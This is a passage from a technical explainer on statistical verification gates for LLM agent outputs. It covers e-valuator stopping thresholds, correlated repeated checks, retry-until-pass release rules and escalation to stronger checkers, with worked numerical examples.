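The formula in the first step estimates how much more common such scores are in failing runs than in successful ones. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The evidence is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 6, so scores like these are about six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones.

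Using the maximum removes the problem of repeated checks, because a run crosses the threshold at some step if and only if its maximum is above the threshold. The developer therefore has to control only one number per run, however many steps it takes.

The developer could set the threshold so that exactly 5% of the successful runs in the sample exceed it, but those runs might have unusually low maximum values by chance. E-valuator allows for this with two error parameters. The first, *α*, is the highest acceptable false-veto rate. The second, *δ*, is the acceptable risk that the chosen threshold exceeds that rate. With *n* successful runs, the threshold is the *k*th lowest maximum, where *k* is the smallest number for which

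Pr[Binomial(*n*, 1 − *α*) ≥ *k*] ≤ *δ*

If both parameters are 5%, the developer needs at least 59 successful runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest maximum in the sample, so it would not have stopped any of those runs. With 200, the threshold is the fifth highest maximum, and it would have stopped four of the runs, or 2%.

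Only successful runs in the second set count towards the 59. If the agent succeeds half the time and the two sets are equal in size, the developer needs about 240 labelled runs in total.

Setting both *α* and *δ* to 5% guarantees an overall false-veto rate of at most *α* + *δ* = 10%, averaged over possible samples, because there is a 5% risk that the threshold is too low. Sadhuka and colleagues set *α* to nine-tenths of the total and *δ* to the rest. With that split, an overall limit of 5% needs at least 116 successful runs.

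Many related methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. The proof for e-valuator makes the stronger assumption that the successful runs used to set the threshold and those in later use are independent draws from the same distribution. Repeated runs of one task, a new version of the agent, or a different mix of tasks would break this assumption.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, and the false-veto rate stayed within the limit on all of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, they report these results for a limit of 40%:

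| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the checker's score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Threshold from step 3, applied to the checker's raw scores | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The difference between the two rates is 24 points for each of the first two rules and 47 points for e-valuator, so combining scores from successive steps separated failing runs from successful ones better than any single score did. Recalibrating the checker's scores did not keep the false-veto rate within the limit, because calibration alone does not determine that rate. The checkers were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. A limit of 40% would also be too loose for many uses.

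E-valuator sometimes saved few tokens. On competition mathematics, it used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the tasks at random would save about as many tokens and leave accuracy at about 48%. In its best result, on one of the six sets, e-valuator kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which is clearly better than random skipping.

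### Adding more checks

If any one of several checks can block an output, their false rejections accumulate. Five independent checks that each reject 5% of correct outputs will together reject 22.6% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). In the running example, that is 181 of the 800 correct outputs, compared with 40 for one check.

Five independent checks would also catch nearly every error. Each misses 40% of wrong outputs, so only 0.4⁵ ≈ 1% would get past all five, or about 2 of 200. But checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because the same gap in knowledge can mislead all of them.

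Suppose none of the five checks can catch 40 of the 200 errors, and each has a 75% chance of catching any of the other 160. One check still catches 120 errors on average, or 60%. Together, the five catch almost all of the 160, but error recall cannot exceed 80%. If the false vetoes are still independent, using five checks instead of one raises recall by about 20 points and adds 141 false vetoes. If the checks also tend to reject the same correct outputs, the combined false-veto rate will be below 22.6%, and it will stay at 5% if they always reject the same ones.

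*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops a theory of repeated checks in which each wrong output has its own chance of passing a check. The errors that pass the first check are disproportionately those with a high chance of passing, so the remaining errors are harder to catch and each further check adds less.

In one of Han's examples, half of the outputs are correct, every check passes all the correct ones, and each check catches 70% of errors on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output is 0.3. Of the outputs that pass all five checks, 95.3% are correct. A developer who assumed the checks were independent would expect 99.8% and underestimate the share of wrong outputs by a factor of about 20.

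If a share *b* of errors always passes, no number of checks can raise pass reliability above

*a* ÷ [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*]

With *a* = 80% and *b* = 20%, as in the five-check example, the limit is 95.2%, assuming no false vetoes. With the independent false vetoes above, five checks would pass 619 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, so pass reliability would be 93.9%.

Adding checks can even lower pass reliability if some errors pass almost every time but few correct outputs do. In another of Han's examples, each check passes an average of 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Pass reliability rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20, because by then the checks have removed most of the correct outputs but not the errors that nearly always pass.

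To measure the correlation, an evaluator can run the check twice on each of the system's own wrong outputs. If *q* is the share of verdicts that are passes and *s* is the share of wrong outputs that pass both times, then

correlation = (*s* − *q*²) ÷ [*q* × (1 − *q*)]

In the running example, *q* is 40%. If the checks were independent, 16% of the wrong outputs, or 32, would pass twice. If 56 (28%) passed twice, the correlation would be (0.28 − 0.16) ÷ 0.24 = 0.5, and the developer should expect little benefit from repeating the check. The developer cannot tell from two verdicts how many errors would pass every time, because an output that passes twice might still fail on the tenth attempt.

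Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The practical advice is to use a different model family or a different source of evidence rather than another check of the same kind. Changing the model may not be enough. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Running the code or looking up a record provides evidence that does not come from any model's judgement.

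### Revising until the check passes

Other systems try again after a veto and release the first answer that passes. Repeated checking then increases the number of released errors, because a system that cannot solve the task gets several chances to produce a wrong answer that the check misses.

The self-check in the running example passes 40% of wrong outputs. If the system makes three wrong attempts and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves that this chance approaches 100% if the system keeps trying and the risk of a misleading pass never falls below some fixed level above zero.

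One proposed release rule accounts for repeated attempts. The developer first collects wrong outputs that received high scores. During use, the system compares each new score with this collection, so a score of 0.8 is weak evidence of correctness if many wrong outputs also reached 0.8. The system adds up this evidence across attempts and releases an output only when the total crosses a fixed threshold.

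E-valuator limits how often the system stops a run that would have succeeded, while Cho and Sun's rule limits how often it releases any output on a task it cannot reliably solve. The rule's guarantee holds only if the wrong outputs in the collection score at least as highly as those the system will produce in use. The rule does not limit the share of released outputs that are wrong, because the system may also release an early mistake on a task it could have solved later. In a test on programming problems, it released fewer premature wrong answers than rules that stopped when confidence was high or when scores had stopped changing much.

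### Escalating to a stronger checker

The system can also send doubtful outputs to a stronger checker, such as a human expert or a full set of tests. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy uses two confidence cut-offs if confidence is calibrated. The system blocks outputs that score below the lower cut-off, releases those above the upper one and sends the rest to the stronger checker.

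The cost rule from the start of this section gives the two cut-offs. Suppose the stronger check costs *S* per output and is always right. Blocking is cheaper than escalating when *p* < *S* ÷ *V*, and releasing is cheaper than escalating when *p* > 1 − *S* ÷ *M*. With *M* = 9, *V* = 1 and *S* = 0.55, the system should block an output when *p* is below 0.55, release it when *p* is above about 0.94, and escalate it in between. With the same *M* and *V*, if the stronger check cost more than 0.9, the system should never use it, because blocking or releasing would always be cheaper.

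With the observed accuracies in the four-level example, this rule blocks the 100 outputs that are 40% accurate, releases the 500 that are 94% accurate (by a narrow margin), and escalates the other 400. The total loss is 40 + 270 + 220 = 530, compared with 600 for the gate without escalation.

That saving depends on the stronger checker being right. If it missed 10% of the 110 wrong outputs in the escalated groups, the released errors would add 99 to the cost and bring it to 629, so the developer would do better not to escalate. A larger model from the same family may miss the same errors as the first model, so the developer should measure the larger model's error recall on the outputs that the system would escalate. Recall on a general sample could be much higher.

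Escalation also saves little if most confidence scores fall in the middle. Score B from the earlier comparison gave 0.8 to every output, so a system using it would have to escalate everything or nothing.

Kiyani and colleagues also describe a method that needs no calibrated confidence. The system adjusts both cut-offs as the stronger checker's results come in. It also sends the stronger checker a small random share of the outputs it would otherwise block or release. Without those random checks, it would receive results only for doubtful outputs and could not detect errors among the outputs it confidently released. They prove that the method keeps both the share of wrong outputs released and the share of correct outputs blocked close to or below limits the developer sets, with an allowance for small samples. The proof assumes that the stronger checker's verdicts are correct.

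### Measuring again after a change

A cut-off applies to the model, checker, prompts and tasks on which the developer measured it. Cho and Sun recommend keeping the release rule but rebuilding the collection of wrong outputs whenever the model, checker or mix of tasks changes. For e-valuator, the developer would need a new set of successful runs. An improvement in the model alone can make a useful gate harmful, as the required ratios of 4 and 19 show.

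The share of outputs that the self-check vetoes can give an early warning, because counting vetoes requires no labels. In the running example, the share is 16%. If accuracy rose to 95% and the self-check kept the same error recall and false-veto rate, the share would fall to about 8%. If the share stayed at 16% despite the higher accuracy, there would be 160 vetoes but only 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs. At least 110 vetoes would therefore fall on the 950 correct outputs, so the false-veto rate would have risen from 5% to at least 11.6%.

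A self-check can start missing more errors and rejecting more correct outputs even while the share of outputs it vetoes stays the same or matches what the developer expected. To detect this, the developer has to keep labelling random samples of both vetoed and passed outputs as correct or incorrect.
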